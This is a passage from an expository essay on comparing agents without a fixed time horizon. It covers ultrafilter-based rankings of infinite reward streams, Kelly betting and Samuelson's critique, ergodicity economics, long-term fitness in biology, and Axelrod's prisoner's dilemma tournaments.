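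Lauwers proves that deleting some entries from a list can always change whether the second agent ranks higher. If the second agent ranks higher, deleting the first entry gives all its turns to the first agent, which then ranks higher. If the second agent does not rank higher, deleting more entries can put it ahead. Every infinite list therefore contains some infinite lists for which the second agent ranks higher and others for which it does not. This makes the collection of lists for which the second agent ranks higher a non-Ramsey set, and Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that proving such sets exist also requires more than dependent choice.

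### Strict verdicts for almost every pair

Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that some complete, sensitive and time-neutral rankings place one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame was therefore mistaken when he also claimed that time neutrality leaves almost all pairs without a strict winner. Greinecker and Nielsen group together streams that finitely many swaps can turn into one another, then extend Svensson's incomplete ranking to a complete ranking of the groups, with no ties between groups. A stream has only countably many rearrangements of this kind, so a randomly drawn rival has zero probability of tying with it.

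This ranking is not explicit either. Its construction uses Szpilrajn's theorem, and Zame's results on definability still apply to it. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* shows that the set of pairs in which the first stream ranks higher is as far from measurable as possible, since the best lower bound on its probability is 0 and the best upper bound is 1. The ranking places one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair, but we can't infer from this how often the first stream ranks higher.

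Zame's claim holds for measurable rankings, such as overtaking. If two agents toss fair coins for their rewards, the lead keeps returning to zero with probability 1, so overtaking leaves them unranked. This gap matters little, because the two agents are equally good by design. A judge who compares expected rewards would rank them as equal, since both have an expected reward of 1/2 at every step. An agent whose coin lands heads 60% of the time will almost certainly overtake one with a fair coin.

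### How a complete ranking picks its winners

A complete ranking must name a winner or an exact tie for every pair of agents, even when the lead keeps changing as the horizon grows. Lauwers describes a way to do this. The method takes the set of all horizons T at which the first agent's total is at least as high as the second's, and ranks the first agent at least as high overall if that set is "decisive". The judge then has to choose which sets are decisive.

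Under the catching-up criterion, the decisive sets of horizons are those that contain every T from some point on. To rank the pairs this criterion leaves unranked, the judge must make more sets decisive while keeping the ranking consistent. The empty set must not be decisive, and any set that contains a decisive set must be decisive too. The horizons that two decisive sets share must also form a decisive set, or the ranking might not be transitive. A collection of decisive sets that obeys these rules is an ultrafilter if, for every set of horizons, it contains either that set or its complement.

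A fixed evaluation horizon is the simplest ultrafilter. If the horizon is T = 100, for example, a set of horizons is decisive when it contains 100. The judge then compares totals at step 100 and ignores all later rewards, which violates sensitivity and time neutrality. A free ultrafilter avoids this because no finite set of horizons is decisive. In effect, it moves the stopping point beyond every finite step. But it must still treat exactly one of the set of odd horizons and the set of even horizons as decisive, because the two sets are complements.

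For example, when c is between 0 and 2, the prompt option (2, 0, 2, 0, …) has the higher running total after every odd-numbered step, and the delayed option (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) has the higher total after every even-numbered step.

| c | Prompt option's lead at odd T | At even T | Better if odd T are decisive | Better if even T are decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | Prompt | Delayed |
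| 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Prompt | Delayed |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.9 | Prompt | Delayed |

The size of the lead makes no difference, and nothing about the agents favours odd or even horizons. A judge could make the multiples of every whole number decisive, which selects the even horizons and settles every other lead that repeats in a fixed cycle. But the streaky agent's lead over the 0.5 agent follows no fixed cycle, so the judge would have to make a further choice there and infinitely many others elsewhere, and no finite description covers all of these choices.

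Such a ranking also violates stationarity. Suppose the odd horizons are decisive and c = 1, so the prompt option wins. Adding a reward of 1 to the start of both streams shifts every lead one step later, and the delayed option now wins.

A judge who accepts a rule of this kind knows that a complete ranking exists but cannot use it to settle a disputed case. Lauwers cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared such existence proofs to news of a treasure without its location. The theorems here also show that no one can state such a rule explicitly.

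### Infinite totals as numbers

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses free ultrafilters to give each stream a value as well as a rank. The values are hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. A stream's value comes from its sequence of totals S₁, S₂, S₃, …, and two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a decisive set of horizons.

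Ord writes ω for the value of 1, 1, 1, …, whose totals are 1, 2, 3, …, so the steady agent A is worth ω. The late starter B has a total of 2T − 2n after T steps, for every T ≥ n, so it is worth 2ω − 2n, which is more than ω for every finite delay n. Raising a single reward by 1 raises the value by exactly 1. This is consistent with Basu and Mitra's theorem, which applies only to real-valued scores.

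Some values depend on the ultrafilter. The totals of 1, −2, 3, −4, … are 1, −1, 2, −2, …, so the stream is worth (ω + 1)/2 if the odd horizons are decisive and −ω/2 if the even ones are. Ord could leave such values undefined or commit to one ultrafilter. He prefers to accept a claim about infinite sums only if it is true for every free ultrafilter. One agent is then better than another exactly when it overtakes the other, so some pairs are again left unranked. Ord concludes that his method's rankings are either incomplete or "ineffable and arbitrary". He thinks overtaking is probably simpler for judges who only want to rank streams. The hyperreal values are useful for measuring how much better one stream is than another, or for comparing gambles between streams.

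Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, since intuitively half of them should make the odd horizons decisive. For the prompt and delayed options, this would give the same verdict as average overtaking. He leaves open how to define such an average in general.

### Accepting gaps

One way to keep the rule explicit is to leave some pairs unranked. Lauwers attributes these gaps to taking an unbiased position, and Asheim and colleagues note that an incomplete ranking may still narrow a choice to a few best options.

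The gaps in the ranking matter only if someone needs to compare the agents they affect. In a finite MDP, average overtaking ranks every pair of agents with finite memory, so a judge who compares only such agents can meet all four demands at once. Restricting the rewards instead does not help, because the proofs hold even when every reward is 0 or 1.

### Ignoring some improvements

Sensitivity requires a verdict when even one reward rises. A weaker condition could require a verdict only when rewards rise at many steps and fall at none. Dubey and Laguzzi (October 2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, review how far one must weaken sensitivity and add a new result. They consider improvements at all but finitely many steps.

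The result depends on which rewards are possible. An explicit, time-neutral numerical score exists if and only if the possible rewards include no endless ladder. An endless ladder is a set of rewards ordered like the integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …), with no lowest or highest member. The rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, … include no such ladder because every nonempty set of them has a lowest member. The interval from 0 to 1 includes one, for example …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ….

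| Improvements must count if they occur at | Time-neutral numerical score |
|---|---|
| Any single step | None |
| Infinitely many steps | None |
| A share of elapsed steps that keeps returning above some positive level | None |
| A share that stays above some positive level | Exists if there are finitely many possible rewards |
| A share that tends to 1 | Exists only if there are finitely many possible rewards |
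| All but finitely many steps, or every step | Exists only if the possible rewards include no endless ladder |

If only finitely many rewards are possible, the lower limit of the running average is a score of the kind in the fourth row. If rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, it fails even the most lenient condition, because 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and 0, 0, 0, … both score 0 even though the first sequence is higher at every step.

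Asking only for an explicit ranking instead of a score rarely helps. In *On the representation and construction of equitable social welfare orders*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti show that no explicit complete ranking meets the condition in the third row either. If the possible rewards include an endless ladder of values, Dubey and Laguzzi find that no such ranking meets the condition on improvements at all but finitely many steps.

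Even where their score exists, it ranks some agents strangely. For rewards 0, 1, 2, …, the judge counts how often each agent receives the lowest reward and prefers the agent that receives it less often. If the counts are equal and finite, the judge compares the counts for the next-lowest reward, and so on. The steady agent A never earns 0, whereas B earns 0 for n steps, so A ranks higher even if B waits only one step and earns twice as much forever after. Two agents that both earn 0 infinitely often tie, even if one succeeds in 99 of every 100 steps and the other in only one. Average reward would be a better measure for a judge interested in long-run performance, even though it ignores some improvements.

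### Is time neutrality the right demand?

Discounting ranks every pair but gives up time neutrality, and γ then determines how long the judge will wait. A judge can limit γ's influence by first comparing the lower limits of the running averages and using discounted totals only to break ties. This rule is complete, sensitive and explicit, and it ranks B above A for every delay. Lauwers mentions a related 1978 proposal by Ferejohn and Page to use broader principles to rule out the worst results of discounting.

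The choice of γ still matters when the long-run averages are equal. Suppose one agent earns an extra 1 at the first step and another earns an extra 2 at step 11. The first agent ranks higher at γ = 0.9, and the second at γ = 0.95.

Someone might also object that time neutrality is the wrong way to express "no horizon". Zame interprets time neutrality as perfect patience, or indifference to the order in which payoffs arrive. But a judge can care about order without having a horizon. Blackwell's criterion, for example, violates time neutrality but does not depend on any particular T or γ. Such a judge might drop time neutrality and require only that an agent with a permanent lead in total reward rank higher.

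No explicit complete ranking can meet this weaker demand either. Lauwers' proof uses sensitivity and time neutrality only to compare streams that are identical or where one ends up permanently ahead, so it still works if the demand about permanent leads replaces both axioms. In these comparisons, the stream with the permanent lead also has the higher discounted total at every γ close enough to 1. So no explicit complete ranking can agree with Blackwell's criterion in every case where that criterion ranks one stream strictly above another.

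### Agents with a finite but unknown lifetime

Real agents stop at some point, even if nobody knows when. If a judge can assign a probability to each possible stopping point, and the agents cannot influence when they stop, ranking them by expected total reward amounts to discounting. This explicitly ranks every pair as long as the expected lifetime is finite. The theorems do not rule it out, because they assume time neutrality, which discounting violates.

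The judge's probabilities now replace the ultrafilter. If p is the probability of stopping after an odd number of steps, the prompt option's expected final lead over the delayed option is 2p − c. A free ultrafilter behaves like a judge whose p is either 0 or 1. With p = 1/2, the judge agrees with average overtaking.

A finite lifetime can still have an infinite expected length. Ord's example is a constant risk of ending whose size is unknown. If every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely, the expected lifetime is infinite, because very low risks contribute so much to it.

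Suppose the chance of reaching step t is 1/t. The agents are certain to stop eventually, but their expected lifetime is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The prompt and delayed options still have a definite ranking, because the lead between them never exceeds 2. The chance of stopping after an odd number of steps is about 0.69, so the prompt option is better when c is below about 1.39.

The same probabilities leave other pairs unranked. One such pair is the streaky agent and a rival that earns 0.5 at every step plus an extra 0.3 at the first. If we multiply each reward by the chance of reaching it and add up the differences, the streaky agent's lead keeps swinging between about −0.20 and 0.15 as we include more steps. Neither agent stays ahead, so the judge has the same problem as with agents that never stop.

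A judge who cannot assign probabilities may still know a range. If the agents will stop between step 100 and step 1,000, only the totals at those horizons matter. With a delay of ten steps, B leads A at all of them, so B is the better agent. The prompt and delayed options remain unranked for any c between 0 and 2, because the range contains both odd and even steps.

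## Growth and survival as measures of success

When an agent reinvests its gains, they compound instead of adding up. An investor's wealth after T periods is the starting wealth multiplied by T growth factors, and a population's size after T generations has the same form. The long-run growth rate seems a natural way to rank such agents because it needs no stopping point.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's growth factor, the long-run growth rate is the average reward, so a one-off gain does not change it.

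### An even-money bet

Suppose two gamblers can repeatedly bet any share of their wealth on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Heads pays a profit equal to the stake, and tails loses the stake. One gambler stakes everything each time. The other stakes 20%, following a rule that John Kelly published in 1956.

Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Staking a fraction f of wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after heads and 1 − f after tails, so the expected log growth per bet is 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f). This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. For any even-money bet with a chance p > 1/2 of winning, the Kelly stake is p − (1 − p).

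| Bets | Expected wealth, staking everything | Expected wealth, staking 20% | Chance that staking everything is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 1.48 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 83 million | 50.5 | 7 × 10⁻²³ |

Staking everything gives higher expected wealth than Kelly betting at every horizon, so it passes the every-T test for expected wealth. But after n bets, all of that expectation, 1.2ⁿ, comes from the one case in which every toss lands heads, and in all other cases the gambler has nothing. The gambler who stakes everything is more likely to be ahead at T = 1, but the Kelly bettor is more likely to be ahead at every later T. Expected wealth and the probability of being ahead can therefore each be used to rank the two strategies in the long run without choosing a horizon, but they give opposite rankings.

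### What Breiman proved

In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman compared Kelly's strategy with every other strategy, including those that adjust the stakes to past results. He assumed independent repetitions of one game with finitely many outcomes, fixed odds and infinitely divisible money. In the table, a rival's shortfall is the Kelly bettor's expected log growth on a bet minus the rival's.

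| Measure | Result | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's wealth divided by Kelly wealth | Approaches a finite limit with probability 1, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1 | None |
| Kelly wealth divided by rival's wealth | Grows without bound, with probability 1, exactly when the rival's shortfalls add up to infinity | The rival never makes a bet that could lose everything |
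| Expected time to reach a target | As the target grows, the rival's extra time approaches its total shortfall divided by the Kelly growth rate | The game is favourable, and the logarithms of the Kelly growth factors are not all whole multiples of one number |
| Chance of reaching a target within n tosses | The Kelly bettor's chance comes arbitrarily close to the best possible as n grows | A coin with a better than even chance of winning |

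For the 60% coin, the Kelly bettor's expected log growth is about 0.0201 per bet, compared with about 0.0150 for a gambler who stakes 10%. If the gambler stakes 10% forever, the total shortfall grows without limit, and so does the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the gambler's. If the gambler switches to the Kelly stake of 20% after 100 bets, the total shortfall is only 0.51, and the gambler needs on average about 25 more bets than the Kelly bettor to reach a distant target.

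Breiman also reports a finding by Dubins and Savage that there is a critical stake. With probability 1, a gambler's wealth grows without limit if the stake is below this level and shrinks to zero if it is above. For this coin the critical stake is about 39% of the gambler's wealth, although every bet above that level is still favourable.

The Kelly bettor's long-run advantage can take many bets to appear. After 100 bets, the Kelly bettor has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of the gambler who stakes 10%, and an 18% chance of being poorer than at the start. After 1,000 bets, the chance of being ahead of that gambler is about 94%.

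Later work removed the assumption of identical, independent bets. Algoet and Cover proved in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) that maximising the expected log return at each stage, given everything known so far, is optimal in the long run no matter how the market behaves. But the investor must know the relevant probabilities, and the growth rate is steady only if the market's statistical behaviour does not change over time.

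### A contest over one period

The same investment rule solves a contest that lasts only one period. Bell and Cover, in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (1980, reprinted 2011), consider two investors who start with one unit each and want only to finish with more than the other. Before investing, each may swap the unit for a random amount that is never negative and averages 1. The optimal policy is to swap it for an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, then invest that amount in the portfolio with the highest expected log return.

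An opponent of this policy finishes ahead with a probability of at most 1/2. In any single period, the ratio r of the opponent's return to the Kelly return has an expected value of at most 1. For a given r, the opponent beats the random amount with a probability of at most r/2, so averaging over r gives an overall probability of at most 1/2.

The random swap is essential. Without it, a bettor who stakes everything on the 60% coin beats the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. If the swap is made and the coin lands heads, the Kelly bettor has up to 2.4 units against the opponent's 2, and is ahead one time in six. If it lands tails, the opponent has nothing and the Kelly bettor is always ahead. The Kelly bettor's overall chance of being ahead is therefore 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 = 1/2.

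Bell and Cover's result therefore does not show that Kelly's plain strategy is best in the short run. The swap also leaves the investor with less than a tenth of a unit 5% of the time, a risk that makes sense for someone who cares only about beating a rival. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (1988), also by Bell and Cover, extends the analysis to other payoffs that depend on the ratio of the two investors' wealth.

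### Samuelson's objection

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Paul Samuelson concedes that a Kelly bettor, who maximises mean log wealth, will beat him with odds that approach certainty as the number of bets grows. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011) gives his objection that a high chance of being ahead is not the same as high expected utility. If utility is any power of wealth, Kelly's strategy is suboptimal at every horizon and never becomes a good approximation to the best strategy.

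Samuelson later illustrated the point with three people, whom Ziemba (2016) describes in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*. Tom's utility is the square root of wealth, Dick's is the logarithm of wealth, and Harriet's is −1 divided by wealth. The table applies their preferences to the 60% coin.

| Person | Best stake | Typical growth per bet | Win rate at which a Kelly bettor would choose this stake |
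|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 38.5% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Dick | 20% | 2.0% | 60% |
| Harriet | 10.1% | 1.5% | 55% |

After 100 bets, Dick has about an 82% chance of being ahead of Tom, but Tom still has no reason to copy him. Under Tom's utility function, making 100 bets at his own stake is as good as multiplying his wealth by 50.5 for certain, while making them at Dick's stake is only as good as multiplying it by 19.8. This gap grows with each additional bet.

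These examples also weaken a common argument for Kelly's rule, that it needs no time horizon. *The numeraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments* (2012) says that choices that maximise expected utility typically depend on the horizon, which it calls "a rather arbitrary input". But on repeated independent bets, Tom's best stake is 38.5% and Harriet's is 10.1% whether they make one bet or a million. Kelly's rule is one of many that need no horizon, and choosing it means choosing an attitude to risk.

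With other utility functions, the horizon matters. Samuelson notes that if utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, no fixed stake is optimal. The best policy usually takes more risk than Kelly's at low wealth and less at high wealth.

### Replies to Samuelson

Harry Markowitz replied that "better in the long run" can have a plain meaning. As Ziemba reports, Markowitz considered two portfolios with different expected log returns. With probability 1, the portfolio with the higher expected log return eventually becomes worth more and stays ahead forever. This is overtaking, applied to realised wealth instead of expected totals. Markowitz did not conclude that an investor with a finite life should choose that portfolio. He also pointed out that Samuelson keeps the utility function for final wealth fixed as the game gets longer. If people instead care about the growth rate they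 achieve, maximising expected log wealth is asymptotically optimal.

Another reply to Samuelson uses his own standard, utility. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* points out that people who maximise the expected value of some other utility function almost surely end up with less utility, by that same function, than if they had maximised growth. Tom, for example, will probably wish he had Dick's wealth. His higher expected utility comes from outcomes that become less likely as the number of bets grows.

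In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) work out which outcomes these are. Over a long horizon, the expected utility of someone like Tom or Harriet depends almost entirely on outcomes with one particular frequency of good and bad results, which differs from the frequency they should expect to see. Each chooses what would be the Kelly stake if that frequency were the true one. Tom therefore bets as if he will win 69% of the time. With a coin that gives him a 60% chance of winning each toss, the chance of winning that often in 1,000 tosses is less than one in a billion.

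Oddly, this means a perfect forecast is worth very little to Tom and Harriet. They would not give up even a tiny fixed share of their growth rate to learn in advance how often the coin will land heads, provided the horizon is long enough. They already act on the frequency that matters most to their expected utility, and better choices at the other frequencies would add comparatively little.

Eden and colleagues do not say whether people should give such rare events so much weight. They cite Chichilnisky, who argues that decision theory should take the fear of catastrophes into account, and Russell, who considers it fanatical to be moved by negligible chances of enormous rewards. Harriet's caution is easier to defend than Tom's optimism if the rare event is ruin. The replies therefore do not refute Samuelson, but they show that anyone who prefers Tom's stake to Dick's over a long horizon is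 relying on luck that almost nobody will have.

Ziemba, who advocates Kelly's approach, accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He reports that he and Hausch simulated a series of 700 bets 1,000 times, starting each run with a wealth of 1,000. Each bet had an average profit of 14% of the stake.

| Strategy | Median final wealth | Lowest | Runs ending above 1,000 | Runs ending above 100,000 |
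|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly stake | 17,269 | 18 | 870 | 166 |
| Half the Kelly stake | 8,043 | 145 | 954 | 1 |

In the worst run, the Kelly bettor lost 98% of the starting wealth despite having the advantage in all 700 bets. *Optimal Betting* (2025) calls the Kelly strategy "rather aggressive" and reviews several justifications for betting only a fraction of the Kelly stake. One is that the true odds are uncertain, and two proposed methods for estimating the Kelly stake from data both lead to smaller stakes.

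Someone interested only in long-run growth might also penalise fluctuations. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides average log growth by its standard deviation, which also requires no time horizon. For the same 60% coin, this measure leads to not betting at all, because the ratio keeps rising as the stake shrinks towards zero.

### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists went wrong by averaging over possible outcomes instead of over time. He calls a quantity ergodic if the two averages are equal. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters (2019) claims that asking whether they are equal resolves many puzzles in economics in a way that experiments can test.

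The standard example is a repeated bet on a fair coin, in which heads raises a person's wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one heads and one tails multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical person loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 131 times the initial amount, median wealth is about 0.5% of the initial amount, and only about 14% of people have gained anything.

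*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) proposes that people maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. This amounts to maximising expected log wealth when gains multiply, as Kelly's rule does, and expected wealth when gains add up. In this theory, the utility function follows from how wealth changes, whereas in standard theory it reflects a person's preferences.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticised Peters in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, and Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complained that the approach had produced few testable implications. Toda interprets the approach as a recommendation to maximise the growth rate. If that interpretation is right, Samuelson's objection applies unchanged, because calling expected wealth non-ergodic does not explain why Tom or Harriet should have Dick's attitude to risk.

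Toda's complaint about testability is too strong, because the theory makes at least one clear prediction, that the same people should take different risks depending on whether gains add or multiply. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, a 2021 experiment, tested this prediction. Participants' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gains multiplied and roughly linear utility when gains added. A fixed utility function does not predict this change. However, the experiment covered only two kinds of wealth dynamics, and evidence about how people choose cannot show how they ought to choose.

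Peters himself noted in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) that a time average matters in practice only if there is enough time for the relevant range of outcomes to occur. Someone who will play the 50%/40% game once has an even chance of gaining 50% or losing 40%, and the long-run loss of 5% a round matches neither result.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the idea to a learning program that chooses what share of its wealth to risk in the 50%/40% game. Risking everything maximises the expected return, but almost every agent that does so fails. PPO, a standard training method, learned policies that were less damaging than this but still lost money over time. Risking a quarter of its wealth each round would have given the program long-run growth of about 0.6% a round.

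*Beyond expected value* (2025) trains agents on a mixture of expected reward and time-average growth, with a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Someone has to choose this parameter, and the choice can change which policy ranks higher. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) treats a player's choice of strategy as a choice between gambles that each take a certain amount of time.

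### Fitness over one generation and many

Biologists face the same problem when they compare organisms by fitness. A common definition uses the expected number of offspring, which covers one generation. In 1953 the geneticist John Thoday proposed defining fitness as the probability of leaving descendants after a very long time, such as 100 million years. In 1984 William Cooper proposed using the expected time until a lineage dies out, which requires no fixed time horizon.

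These two long-term measures can rank lineages differently. For example, one lineage might be certain to last 1,000 generations, while another has a 90% chance of lasting 10 and a 10% chance of lasting 20,000. By Thoday's measure, the first is fitter if the chosen date is generation 500, and the second is fitter if it is generation 5,000. By Cooper's measure, the second is fitter because it is expected to last 2,009 generations, although it will probably disappear first. Expected survival time is the sum of the chances of surviving to each generation, so Cooper's measure in effect adds up Thoday's over all dates.

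The philosophers John Beatty and Susan Finsen helped develop the view that fitness is an organism's propensity to leave offspring. In 1989 they acknowledged that it does not specify how many generations ahead to count, and that short-term and long-term fitness can differ.

In 2001, Elliott Sober discussed the sex ratio as a case where two mothers can have equal numbers of offspring but different expected numbers of grandchildren. Suppose the next generation of a population has three daughters for every son, and one mother has ten sons while another has ten daughters. Every grandchild in the population has one father and one mother, so a son has on average three times as many children as a daughter. The mother of sons can therefore expect three times as many grandchildren as the mother of daughters. Sober accepted that long-term fitness is a coherent idea, but did not think it made the short-term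 concept redundant. The number of offspring still matters for explaining how a population changes from one generation to the next.

### A lineage that loses most years

Reproduction multiplies a population, so one bad year can wipe out the gains of many good ones. For example, an annual plant might come in two types, bold and cautious. In a good year, each seed that germinates leaves 2 seeds, and in a dry year it leaves 0.05 on average. Seeds that stay dormant survive unchanged. All the bold type's seeds germinate every year, but only half the cautious type's do, so the cautious type's numbers are multiplied by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.525 in a dry one. The table shows what happens if every fifth year is dry.

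| Year | Bold type | Cautious type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 (dry) | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| 10 (dry) | 0.6 | 7.1 |

The cautious type grows more slowly in four years out of five but leads permanently from year 5. Biologists call this bet-hedging and compare such types by geometric mean fitness, the constant yearly factor that would produce the same long-run growth. This factor is about 0.96 for the bold type and 1.22 for the cautious one. If each year instead has a 20% chance of being dry, the bold type still has more expected seeds at every horizon, because its average yearly factor is 1.61, compared with 1.305 for the cautious type. But its chance of being ahead is about 38% after 10 years and 0.6% after 100.

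This result depends on a dry year affecting every seed at once. If each type's seeds were spread every year over many separate places, 20% of them dry, the bold type would grow faster, by a factor of about 1.61 a year compared with 1.305 for the cautious type. The average over possible outcomes, which Peters warns against, would then describe what happens to the population. Whether the geometric or the ordinary mean is the right measure therefore depends on how widely the risks are shared.

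In 2013 Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey defined an organism's fitness by a long-run growth rate: the expected logarithm of the number of its descendants, divided by time, in the limit as time goes to infinity. This definition avoids the need to choose a generation at which to count descendants. Taken literally, it makes the expected logarithm infinitely negative if there is any chance of extinction, so lineages that may die out need separate treatment. It also can't distinguish between types that persist in steady numbers once crowding has stopped a population's growth, because they all have a long-run growth rate of zero. Biologists often compare types in such populations by how fast each would spread when rare.

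The growth rate can define success without a time horizon only if the judge cares about typical outcomes and can assume that conditions will stay the same. In the plant example, suppose the share of dry years falls from 20% to 5% after year 50. The bold type then typically grows faster, but the cautious type already has a lead of more than 100,000 to one, so the bold type needs about 77 years to catch up. A judge who counts seeds will typically rank the cautious type higher at year 100 but the bold type higher at year 200. The long-run growth rate is higher for the bold type regardless of when the climate changed or how late the bold type takes the lead. If the climate keeps alternating between ever longer wet and dry periods, there may be no long-run growth rate.

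## Strategies in repeated games

The agents compared so far have mostly earned their rewards independently. In a repeated game, each player's reward depends on what all the players do, so the length of play can change how they behave as well as how many rewards the judge counts. Game theorists call a player's policy a strategy.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a known end

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses these rewards:

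| Player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but two defectors earn 1 each when they could have earned 3.

Suppose both players know that the game will last exactly T rounds. Nothing follows round T, so both defect in it. Neither player's choice in round T − 1 can then affect round T, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, holds for any finite T, however large.

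Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other reasons the same way. If the opponent instead plays tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, the best reply over ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and then defect. This earns 32, whereas constant defection earns 14. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that even a small chance of facing tit for tat can lead rational players to cooperate until near the end of a long game.

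### When nobody knows the last round

Now suppose that another round follows each one with probability w. Each player's expected total is then a discounted sum with γ = w.

Tit for tat depends only on the opponent's last move, so playing against it is like a Markov decision process with two states, one in which it is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. One of three replies is therefore always best: cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or alternate, starting with defection.

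| w | Average number of rounds | Cooperate: 3/(1 − w) | Defect: 5 + w/(1 − w) | Alternate: 5/(1 − w²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

Against tit for tat, cooperation does at least as well as constant defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which means w ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternation when 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, which means w ≥ 2/3. When w ≥ 2/3, which means matches last at least three rounds on average, two tit for tat players are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The best reply is constant defection when w is below 1/4 and alternation when w is between 1/4 and 2/3.

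Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, whatever w is. A single tit for tat player among constant defectors earns one point less per match than they do, because it cooperates in the first round. Axelrod points out that a small cluster of tit for tat players can still succeed. At w = 0.9, tit for tat earns an average of 30 points per match against itself and 9 against a defector, while a defector earns 10 against another defector. If nearly all the defectors' matches are with one another, members of the cluster outscore them when more than 1/21 of the members' matches are among themselves.

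### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for two prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which every program played every other. Tit for tat won the first, which had 14 entries and matches of a known length. The second had 62 entries from six countries, or 63 in some accounts, which include a program that Axelrod added to play at random.

Axelrod announced that each match in the second tournament would have a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, so that programs could not exploit a known last round. This gives a median length of 200 moves and a mean of about 289. In practice, he drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. He published only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308) and an average of 151, so the fifth was presumably 156.

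Tit for tat won again. All but one of the top 15 programs were "nice", meaning they never defected first. The exception, by Paul Harrington, came eighth.

Axelrod notes that tit for tat succeeds without outscoring any player it meets. It never defects more often than its opponent, so it can only tie or lose a match. In the first tournament it lost by 236 to 241 to Joss, a program that copied it but sometimes defected without provocation. Tit for tat came first on total points over all matches, but it would score zero at every horizon if success were measured by matches won.

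Axelrod then used the scores from the second tournament to simulate competition over many generations. Each program's share of the next generation was proportional to its current share multiplied by its average score against the current population. No new programs could appear. Harrington's program spread for about the first 200 generations, then declined as the programs it exploited died out. By generation 1,000 it had practically disappeared, and tit for tat was the most common program and still growing faster than any other.

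A population with only three strategies shows the same pattern. The table is calculated from equal starting shares and the expected scores for w = 0.9.

| Generation | Always defect | Tit for tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 26.0% |
| 4 | 41.3% | 38.7% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 40.6% | 41.6% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 66.0% | 13.5% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 85.8% | 13.8% |

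The defectors do well while there are many unconditional cooperators to exploit. Defectors are the largest group through generation 4, and tit for tat is the largest from generation 5. Judging this contest therefore requires considering two horizons, the length of a match and the number of generations.

### Later replications

Only the published report of the first tournament survives, but the programs submitted to the second still exist. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which originally came third, won about 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so with different random numbers Borufsen's program could well have won.

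Among the top programs, Danny Champion's changed rank the most, falling from second place to twelfth. Its surviving code contained a bug that could carry information over from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug but could not tell whether it had affected the original result.

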